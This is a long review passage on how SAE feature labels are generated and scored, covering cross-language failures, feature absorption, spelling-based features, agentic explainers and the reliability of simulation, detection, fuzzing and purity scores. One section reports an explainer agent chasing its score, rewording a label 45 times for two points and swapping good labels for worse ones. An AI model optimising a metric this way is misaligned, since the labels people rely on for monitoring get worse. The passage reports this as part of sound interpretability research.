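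Most corpora used for labelling are largely English, and labels based on them may not hold in other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. For 300 sentences, Karne selected Gemma-3-27B features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a meaning. These features failed to activate on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed to activate up to 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin script, although the two versions differed only in their letters.

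Karne notes that the fourfold gap is an upper bound, because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. The test also measured the features only at the last token of each sentence, so some may have been active earlier in the Serbian version. Even so, someone who uses a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model cannot tell from the label that the feature may work less well in Serbian.

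### Strong and weak activations

Even within one corpus, a feature's highest activations can differ from the rest. The weaker activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature were less often on Arabic, so its top examples alone would have made it look more specific to Arabic than it is. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that in the Gemma-2-2B features they examined, activations below the top level made up more than 98% of the total and were much noisier.

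Sampling more widely also has drawbacks. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from top examples were concise and accurate for those examples but missed much of the feature's other activity. Random samples produced labels that covered more of this activity but sometimes fit the strongest cases less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range could produce a label too broad to mean anything.

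The images that activate a feature most strongly can be outliers. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for weakly stained tissue that may be most active on empty slides, which have no stain at all. Given only those slides, an explainer might label the feature "blank image". For tissue slides, the best labels came from images sampled above the 40th percentile of the feature's activations, with an F1 of 69.9%. Labels from the most extreme images scored 63.6%. Satellite photographs gave a similar result. For synthetic faces, which have few such outliers, the best cut-off was the 80th percentile.

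### Similar inputs that don't activate the feature

A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature is active on harmful requests in general, but its top-activating examples show only that it is active on some of them. They don't show the feature's *sensitivity*, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating examples.

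To measure it, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten more of the same kind. If *x*ⱼ is the *j*th new text, the feature's sensitivity is

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x_j)>0\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the feature is active anywhere in the text and 0 if it isn't. The method needs no label, so a low result can't come from a badly worded one. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the request made the new texts *less* likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general.

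Most features of a million-feature Gemma-2 SAE scored well. But of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so chance may explain some of the 82. A feature that responds to 80% of such texts has about a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. Chance can't plausibly explain the 23, because the same feature has less than a 0.01% chance of responding to two or fewer.

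Human judges called 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, as well as 83% of texts that did activate it. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and features that stopped responding to shortened examples. This removed about four fifths of the features in the million-feature SAE, so the results may not represent the excluded features.

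One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active instead. The SAE's activity penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one active feature than for two. An explainer who sees geometry and calculus in the mathematics feature's top examples labels it "mathematics", since the examples don't show that algebra is missing. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger, so features in a larger dictionary can be more specific but less reliable as detectors.

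### Spelling mistaken for meaning

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B labelled "references to coffee". The feature activated on the letters "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The label was wrong about both the feature's inputs and its effects. Another feature, labelled as the word "Morocco", responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".

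Mistakes like this are easy to make because "coff" nearly always means coffee in ordinary text. Suppose that 2% of the feature's activations are on "coffin" and are no stronger or weaker than the others. The chance that 20 random examples include no coffins is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

With 40 examples, the chance that none contains "coffin" is still 45%. In that case "coffee" is a reasonable conclusion, and even a more capable explainer would have no evidence against it.

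Other labels were wrong about the contexts in which a feature was active. A feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on mentions of photographic exposure. Another had a label about climate change but was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

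Labels can also suggest distinctions that aren't there. Layer 18 alone had five features whose labels mentioned coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on them. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. They did find a coffee feature that worked well in English, German and Japanese. They chose their cases by hand, so the study shows that these errors occur but not how often.

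### Nineteen failures in 50 explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne give a rough error rate. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared delphi's explanations with ones written by people. They required each explanation to cover most of the feature's activity, including its weaker and unusual cases, to be short, to have clear limits, and to mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50, or 38%, failed:

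| Problem | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Poor sensitivity: too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Missed the feature's role on the output side | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

"Sensitivity" here describes the explanation, while Tian and colleagues use the word for a property of the feature. An explanation can be too broad for a feature that responds reliably to a narrow set of inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne also cite Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but most features in that study scored well.

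One factual error was delphi's explanation "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". One unclear explanation used 89 words to list days of the week and markers of time ranges, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

The missed output roles are harder to fix. One feature helped the model predict a next word related to applications, but delphi's explanation described the preceding text. Paulo and colleagues describe a similar feature that makes a model produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and these places have little else in common. To describe the feature by its inputs, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts those words, but the feature's effect on the output is easy to state.

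With a sample of 50, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Only two of the 50 explanations were simply false, and Delphi's ordinary explainer had little chance of describing output roles because it isn't shown which tokens a feature promotes.

### Showing the explainer what doesn't activate the feature

One remedy is to add examples on which the feature is inactive. If "coffee" is marked as active and "cappuccino" as inactive, the contrast suggests that the feature may depend on spelling. Ideally, the inactive example is a *near miss*, which differs from an active example only in lacking the feature's concept, but real near misses are hard to find.

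Meissen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing inactive images: drawing them at random, searching for the real images most similar to an active image with the concept removed, and using an image generator to make a version of an active image without the concept. The table shows F1 scores in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the explainer. For the similar real images, it shows the score of the better of two search methods.

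| Inactive images | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated images | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random inactive images improved the labels a little on all three collections. Similar real images gave worse labels than no inactive images, probably because they also differed from the active ones in ways unrelated to the feature. Generated images were best only for faces, where a generator can remove a pair of glasses without changing the rest of the image. It's much less clear what a satellite photograph of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, random images worked better than generated ones when a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the labels.

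### Agents that try to disprove their own labels

The explainer can also select contrasts as it works, rather than receive a set chosen in advance. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an *agent*, a language model that can use tools over many steps. It could look at weaker activations, read the tokens that a feature promotes, steer the model, and write new texts to test whether they activated the feature.

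The agent's most useful tool tested a proposed label on four kinds of text that the agent wrote: texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differed only in the supposed concept, and unusual cases meant to prove the label wrong. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent tried sentences about music videos. The feature stayed inactive, and the agent concluded that it responds to recorded evidence. The agent also corrected delphi's label for another feature, which was based on the preposition "on" although the feature responds to nouns related to television.

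On 27 features, however, the agent's labels did no better than delphi's at predicting where a feature would be active. They averaged 81.6% over three tests, and delphi's averaged 83.8%. Labels by human experts, who could also test prompts and steer the model, averaged 67.6%. Some of the human labels scored badly because they included more detail. For one feature, delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on one of the tests. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%.

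The agent was trying to raise these scores, which may explain why its labels came to resemble delphi's. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used steering, since a label describing the feature's effects would not have scored better. Sometimes it found a good label early and then replaced it with a worse one. It also cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times the $0.0002 that Paulo and colleagues estimate for a single explanation. That might be acceptable for a few important features, but not for a whole dictionary.

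### Labels in a restricted language

Boggust and colleagues changed the language of the labels to *semantic regexes*, named after regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. A semantic regex can contain three kinds of part: a *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches any form of a word, and a *field* matches a category of meaning. An explainer can put these parts in sequence, offer alternatives or restrict them to a context. For example, the label for a feature that represents times followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

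This forces the explainer to choose between spelling and meaning, which the label "references to coffee" leaves open. The string "coff" would be a symbol, and coffee as a topic would be a field. But the explainer still bases its choice on the examples it sees. If none of them contains the word "coffin", it may well choose the field even if the feature responds to the string.

Semantic regexes are shorter than ordinary explanations, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for Neuronpedia's 20-example set-up. They are also more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues labelled the same features repeatedly from different samples of each feature's examples, 33.6% of the semantic regexes were identical, while none of the ordinary explanations were. Consistent labels make it easier to spot two features that do the same thing.

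When a scorer used the labels to pick out passages that activate the feature, semantic regexes scored 0.79 to 0.81 on three SAEs, while ordinary-language explanations scored 0.85 to 0.86. The two did about equally well when a language model had to write new activating texts from the label. Boggust and colleagues describe the accuracy of semantic regexes as on par with ordinary language, which slightly overstates the first result.

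They also asked 24 AI practitioners to write phrases that should activate a feature and one near miss that shouldn't. For nine of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the semantic regex as with the ordinary label. One participant who saw the ordinary label for the "p.m." feature wrote about evening times without including "p.m.", but nobody who saw the regex did this. A regex's brevity sometimes misled people too, as when many who saw the one for days of the week wrote a single word such as "Monday". This activated the feature only slightly because it responds more strongly to days in full sentences. The researchers chose features for which both labels were accurate, so the results show how well people understand correct labels but don't measure how often labels are correct.

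### Human review of a whole dictionary

People can catch errors that automatic checks miss, but they can't check every feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extends a small number of human judgments to a whole dictionary. For each of 16,384 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the system shows 20 examples from across the activation range, along with explanations by three language models. An expert judges selected features, and a simple classifier learns from these judgments and labels the rest.

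The expert first compares similar features, because some faults can't be seen by looking at one feature alone. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature had a plausible explanation, but the boundary between them was arbitrary. The expert then decides whether the remaining features have good explanations. If an explanation is poor, either it missed a pattern of spelling or context, or the examples have no coherent pattern.

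Three experts each used the system for about two hours and assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features themselves. The classifier then categorized the rest. Overall, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as well explained, and 43% to 46% as having no coherent pattern. The explainers had missed a pattern in only 5% to 9%.

The parts of these figures that come from the classifier are not very reliable. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, made reference judgments for 233 features. The experts' judgments agreed with these fairly well, scoring 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every category equally, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The three experts' pooled judgments scored 0.62, compared with 0.36 for a rule based only on automatic scores. Human review helped most with the features that the reference set classed as having no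 coherent pattern, since the rule accepted 58% of them as well explained.

### What a stronger explainer can fix

Boggust and colleagues tested whether a more capable explainer would remove bad labels, as it should if most of them came from careless reading. They replaced GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o on 520 features of GPT-2 and measured how well texts written from each label activated the feature, on a scale where 0 means no better than random texts and 1 means perfect separation from them.

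| Set-up | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, as a list of tokens and values | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Twenty examples, as marked text | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Semantic regex from ten examples | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The larger model helped considerably with only five examples, but the smaller one did even better with 20 in a more readable format. The comparison has limits, since the larger model also replaced the smaller one in the test itself, and newer models are much stronger than both. But Karne similarly found that the failures in Serbian followed the same pattern whether Claude Sonnet or the cheaper Gemini Flash Lite had written the labels.

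Explainers can do well when a feature has a clear meaning. Meissen and colleagues trained directions to detect known facial attributes and had GPT-4.1 name them from examples. Its labels scored 85% to 88%, compared with 88% for the attributes' real names. For SAE features on the same faces, the best labels scored only 67%. The experts who used DECODE also found fault with the features more often than with the explanations. They found no coherent pattern in 61 of the features they judged themselves, and in 20 others they found a pattern that the explanations had missed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 61 may have had an output role that their inputs didn't reveal.

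Explainers still make their own errors, and Meng and colleagues found many inaccurate explanations even for features with a coherent pattern. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's review, an explainer that read and wrote better might have avoided the two factual errors and the three unclear explanations. For the seven explanations that were too broad or too narrow, the explainer probably needed other examples, including some where the feature was inactive. A very capable explainer might have inferred some of the seven missed output roles from the words that follow the active tokens, but a list of the tokens each feature promotes would have shown these roles more directly.

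## Scoring an explanation by predicting activations from it

An explanation based on a few dozen examples is a guess about how a feature behaves on other text. In most automatic tests of that guess, a scorer makes predictions using only the explanation and the new text, and a program compares those predictions with the feature's recorded activations.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the best-known of these tests, *simulation*. They gave GPT-4 the five excerpts, each 64 tokens long, on which a neuron was most active, and it wrote a short explanation. In a separate run, GPT-4 received only that explanation and some new excerpts, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations:

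$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here *a*ₜ is the true activation on token *t*, *â*ₜ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages over all tokens in the test set.

Suppose the true activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and the scorer predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists have a mean of 2. Subtracting it gives (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). The products of matching entries add up to 60, and the squares add up to 48 and 80, so

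$$r=\frac{60}{\sqrt{48\times 80}}\approx 0.97$$

The scorer missed the weak activation on the last token, but this cost very little. If it instead predicts (0, 0, 8, 8, 0), the mean prediction is 3.2, the products add up to 32, and the squares of the predictions' deviations add up to 76.8:

$$r=\frac{32}{\sqrt{48\times 76.8}}\approx 0.53$$

One strong false alarm therefore nearly halves the score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) points out that multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the correlation unchanged, so (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would also score 0.97.

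Bills and colleagues used correlation as a cheap substitute for a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The score is

$$1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{predicted}}}{D_{\mathrm{mean}}}$$

where *D* is the average change, and the denominator comes from replacing every activation with the neuron's mean. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the mean score 0. This *ablation score* gives more weight to errors that affect the output. It still doesn't require the explanation to describe the neuron's effects, because accurate predictions of its activity preserve those effects automatically.

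### What the neurons of GPT-2 XL scored

Most of the explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Scores fell in deeper layers. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting" and said that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

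Part of the problem was probably that many of the neurons are polysemantic. Bills and colleagues also started from random directions in activation space, then repeatedly explained each direction and adjusted it to raise its score. In layer 10, these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. However, the procedure changes each direction to fit its explanation, so the high scores are partly a product of the method.

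The scores also depended on the test texts. Most neurons are rarely active, so five random excerpts may contain no strong activation, in which case the correlation is mostly noise. Bills and colleagues therefore also used *top-and-random* sets, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes as five of the most strongly activating excerpts plus five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores on these sets were more encouraging.

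Part of an explanation's score on a top-and-random set comes from predicting which excerpts activate the neuron, rather than which tokens within them do. Chen took 400 neurons from OpenAI's data and assigned every token in an excerpt that excerpt's true average activation. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.288 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

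A test set with only top-activating excerpts has the opposite weakness. The scorer still has to find the right tokens, but it never sees ordinary text on which it should predict no activation. Such a set also inflates the scores of explanations based on top examples, because it leaves out the weaker activations that those explanations tend to miss. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, makes the same criticism of studies in which people judge explanations from the highest-activating inputs alone.

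### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Adding random excerpts doesn't fully solve this problem. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) explains that scoring on top-and-random sets penalizes predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, so it tends to accept overly broad explanations.

An example from EleutherAI shows why. A feature is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label *the word "stop"* is too broad, and the label *"stop" after "don't"* is too narrow. Suppose a test set has ten excerpts of 64 tokens. Five are top-activating excerpts with one active "stop" each, which follows "don't" in three of them and "won't" in two. The other five are random and don't contain "stop". With the broad label, the scorer picks exactly the five active tokens and the score is 1. With the narrow label, it finds three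 of the five and the score is 0.77.

The broad label loses points only if the test set includes other uses of "stop". If each random excerpt contained one, its score would fall to 0.70. When a feature is rare and both the activations and the predictions are simply on or off, the correlation is roughly

$$r\approx\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

*Precision* is the share of predicted tokens that are really active, and *recall* is the share of active tokens that the scorer predicted. If only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't" in ordinary text, the broad label's precision is 10% and its true correlation is about 0.32, so a score of 1 would hide nearly all of its error.

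Correlation is therefore sensitive to both kinds of error, provided that they show up in the test texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) confirms this with a simulated neuron that matches a concept perfectly. Labels that missed half of the neuron's active inputs lowered recall by 0.5 and left precision unchanged, while labels that covered twice as many inputs as they should lowered precision by 0.5 and left recall unchanged. Correlation fell in both cases. For rare concepts, rank correlation barely changed in either case, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all of the ranked inputs.

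### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this work is unnecessary for SAE features, which are 0 on nearly every token. The most important test of an explanation is whether it separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

In *detection*, the scorer receives the explanation and five passages in random order, and marks each passage 1 if it contains what the explanation describes and 0 if it doesn't. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The score is the *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer marks 1 and the share of inactive passages that it marks 0, so guessing gives 50%.

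With the broad label, the scorer accepts all the activating passages and rejects nearly all the random ones, since few of them contain "stop", for a score close to 100%. With the narrow label, it accepts only half of the activating passages if "don't" and "won't" are equally common, for a score of 75%. If every inactive passage contained an ordinary "stop", the broad label would score only 50%, while the narrow one would still score 75%.

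In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. In its version, EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range and marked the active tokens in five of them and random inactive tokens in the other two. Fuzzing therefore gives low scores to labels that describe the right kind of passage but the wrong words. It is no better than detection at showing that the "stop" label is too broad, because a randomly marked token is almost never another "stop".

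A label can score well on one of these tests and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "is needed" and on some uses of "is". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90% on fuzzing but only 43% on detection. The label was specific enough for the scorer to recognise a marked verb, but too vague for it to tell which of the many passages with such verbs would activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 97% on fuzzing but had a simulation score of only 0.19. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognise that the marked text was part of a link, while in simulation it had to work out which part was active.

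Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. This makes sense, because fuzzing and simulation both depend on individual tokens. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 explanations, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Detection and fuzzing are both much cheaper than simulation. With 100 passages per feature and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by simulation. Simulation would cost $18,700 with a provider that doesn't reveal the model's token probabilities, because the scorer then has to write out its predictions one token at a time.

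They also scored pairs of labels for the same feature, one based on its top examples and one on examples from its whole activation range:

| Feature and label | Based on | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers: things that separate or protect | Top examples | 80% | 74% |
| Buffers: the same, plus "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | Whole range | 95% | 93% |
| Food: meals, leftovers, eating and serving | Top examples | 89% | 89% |
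| Food: words near prepositions, articles and words for quantity | Whole range | 57% | 54% |

The buffer label that left out "Buffy" was too narrow and lost points on the activating passages. The second food label was so broad that it fitted almost any sentence and scored little better than guessing. Random passages can therefore expose an extremely broad label, but not one that is broad only within a rare topic. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. They suggest using passages that activate similar features instead, and cite work in which many explanations failed to tell such features apart.

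### Responsiveness and purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a feature's activity predicts whether a text fits the feature's label, the reverse of predicting the activity from the label. For each feature, Puri and colleagues take 500 sentences, 50 from among the most strongly activating and 450 from lower parts of the range. GPT-4o mini rates each sentence 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label, without seeing the activations. They then discard the sentences rated 1, which are the hardest to judge. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as the larger GPT-4o for 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated 0, but for only 45% of those that GPT-4o rated 1.

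*Responsiveness* measures how reliably the sentences that fit the label have higher activations than those that don't:

$$G=\big|\,2\,P(a_c>a_n)-1\,\big|$$

Here *a*_c is the activation on a randomly chosen sentence that fits, and *a*_n is the activation on one that doesn't. *G* is 1 if the fitting sentence always has the higher activation, and 0 if it does half the time.

*Purity* uses the same ratings but gives more weight to the strongest activations. One ranks the sentences by how strongly they activate the feature, from strongest to weakest. For each sentence that fits the label, one then calculates what share of the sentences ranked at or above it fit. Purity is the average of these shares, a measure known as *average precision*. It is low when sentences that don't fit the label also activate the feature strongly.

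Suppose the "stop" feature is active on 50 of the 500 sentences, with "don't" in half of them and "won't" in the other half. The narrow label fits only 25 of the 500 sentences. A fitting sentence has a higher activation than all 450 inactive sentences and about half of the 25 with "won't", so *P* is about 0.97 and responsiveness is about 0.95, which are both very high. Purity is only about 0.5, because about half of the sentences near the top of the ranking don't fit the label. Purity is therefore much better at detecting a label that names just one of the things a feature responds to.

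All 50 active sentences fit the broad label. If none of the inactive ones contains "stop", both scores are 1. Puri and colleagues found a real case of this, in which the label "belt" scored high on both measures for a feature that represents the expression "under someone's belt". Another feature's label was so broad that both scores were low, presumably because the label fitted many sentences on which the feature was weak or inactive. As in detection, a broad label's scores depend on how often it fits ordinary text.

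### Writing new texts from the label

A *generation test* checks a label by having a language model write texts about it and seeing whether they activate the feature. In Puri and colleagues' version, called *clarity*, GPT-4o mini writes texts that express the label in different styles and contexts. The researchers run these texts through the model that contains the feature and compare the feature's activations with those on ordinary sentences, using the same formula as for responsiveness. If a feature for "under someone's belt" is labeled "belt", its clarity score is low because texts about leather belts and seat belts don't activate it.

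The label *the word "stop"* also scores poorly on this test, since most texts written from it will lack "don't" or "won't" before the word. The narrow label scores perfectly, because every text written from it contains "don't stop" and activates the feature. A generation test can't reveal what a label leaves out, since the writer has no reason to include it. Boggust and colleagues similarly note that slightly narrow labels do well on generation tests, while slightly broad ones do well on detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity.

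Other generation tests differ mainly in how they turn the activations into a score. EleutherAI counts how many of ten new texts activate the feature, and found that many explanations produced texts that failed to activate it. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, which subtracts the average activation on unrelated text from the average on the new texts and divides the difference by the standard deviation. They also describe a version for image models, used to evaluate a system called MAIA. GPT-4 turns a label into seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures, and an image generator produces the pictures.

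A correct label can still get a low score because the writer may misunderstand it or produce unnatural text. Tian and colleagues also found that some features stay inactive even on texts that people can't distinguish from the features' real activating examples.

Clarity scores suggest that many published labels are too broad. Puri and colleagues tested Neuronpedia's explanations for two SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Average clarity was 0.43 for the SAE with 16,000 features and 0.29 for the one with 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. A larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, and Puri and colleagues think that explainers have difficulty describing the finer distinctions. If so, an explanation of the general topic would still fit the feature's strongest examples, but new texts written from it would often fail to activate the feature.

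### Choosing among candidate explanations

Researchers can also use scores to choose a label by having the explainer write several candidates, scoring each on the same passages and keeping the best. Puri and colleagues describe how Transluce did this with simulation scores for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B, then trained a smaller explainer on the highest-scoring explanations. The smaller model's explanations scored higher than GPT-4o mini's. Bills and colleagues instead improved a single explanation in steps. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, they measured the neuron's activity on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation to fit the results.

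A test's weaknesses matter more when it is used to select explanations, because explanations that benefit from those weaknesses are more likely to be chosen. Puri and colleagues evaluated Transluce's explanations with their own measures of clarity, responsiveness and purity. Explanations for the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than those for the whole sample, and lower purity. Explanations that Puri and colleagues generated for the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to the fact that Transluce's explainer was trained on explanations selected for their simulation scores.

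Combining tests with opposite weaknesses works better. Suppose the candidates for the "stop" feature are the broad label, the narrow label and the correct one, *"stop" after "don't" or "won't"*. Detection with random passages scores the broad and correct labels at about 100% and the narrow label at about 75%, so it rules out the narrow label but can't separate the other two. A generation test scores the broad label low and the other two high, so only the correct label does well on both tests.

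The winning explanation also needs a score on new passages, since the best of many candidates has usually been a little lucky on the passages used to select it. Small differences between candidates may mean nothing, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that scores change with the sample of passages, and Chen shows that a scorer can pass some tests without using the explanation.

### Scoring a list of words

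All these tests accept any text as a label, including a list of words from vocabulary lookup. Puri and colleagues applied the logit lens to SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and used the ten highest-ranked words as each feature's label. The lists averaged 0.38 for clarity, 0.65 for responsiveness and 0.61 for purity. Neuronpedia's explanations scored 0.43, 0.67 and 0.60 on the same measures, so the lists did almost as well without using activating examples.

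For image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, as the scorer in a simulation test. SigLIP predicts a neuron's activation on each image from the label, so the label can be a single word. Labels from several earlier methods, including CLIP-Dissect, scored poorly.

A low score is harder to interpret for a word list than for an explanation, because the list describes what the feature promotes, while the tests measure what activates it. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on a mix of function words and punctuation and promotes "she", "her" and "herself". A scorer given these three words would look for passages that contain them and would often be wrong. The list could accurately describe the feature's effect on the model's output and still fail every test in this group, so checking it requires steering.

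High scores also need careful interpretation, especially when the explanation is a single word. The best one-word label for the "stop" feature is "stop", but that label is too broad, and detection with random passages doesn't reveal this.

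## How reliable the scores are

If an explanation scores 0.7 on one set of passages, it should score about 0.7 on another set of the same kind. If someone replaces it with the explanation of an unrelated feature, the score should be much lower. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran checks like these, and the scores often failed them.

### Repeating a test with one thing changed

For *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, researchers at ETH Zürich measured how much simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores change when the features stay the same. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland, with up to 267 features in each test. They changed one step at a time:

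- the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub)
- the sample (five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate a feature most)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording (the original explanation and three paraphrases of it)

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To summarise the results, the researchers used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

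$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{between}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much features differ from one another, and the second measures how much a single feature's score changes between repeats. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. If the ICC is 0, a feature's score on one repeat does not help predict how it will compare with other features on the next.

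In each cell of the table, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

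Rewording an explanation had little effect on its simulation score, which suggests that the scorer responds to what the explanation means. Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases as well as scoring them, which may have helped, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini still gave an ICC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Changing only the sample, on the other hand, brought the ICC for simulation down to about zero. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero when a feature's own scores vary more than chance would predict from the differences between features.)

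For one Pythia-160M feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, for all five samples. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanation hardly changed, most of the difference in simulation scores must come from the test passages. Checking whether an explainer gives consistent explanations therefore won't reveal an unreliable score.

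Some of the low figures may be specific to this set-up. The study's simulation prompt asks for one number per text instead of one per token, and a correlation based on so few numbers is noisy. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples. With more than 200 features, chance would move the average by only a few hundredths, so something about each sample probably affected most features at once.

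The fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so the scorer did only slightly better than guessing. Detection used ten activating and ten inactive passages per feature, so one changed answer moved a feature's score by 0.05, about as much as features typically differed from one another.

### Steady averages and changing rankings

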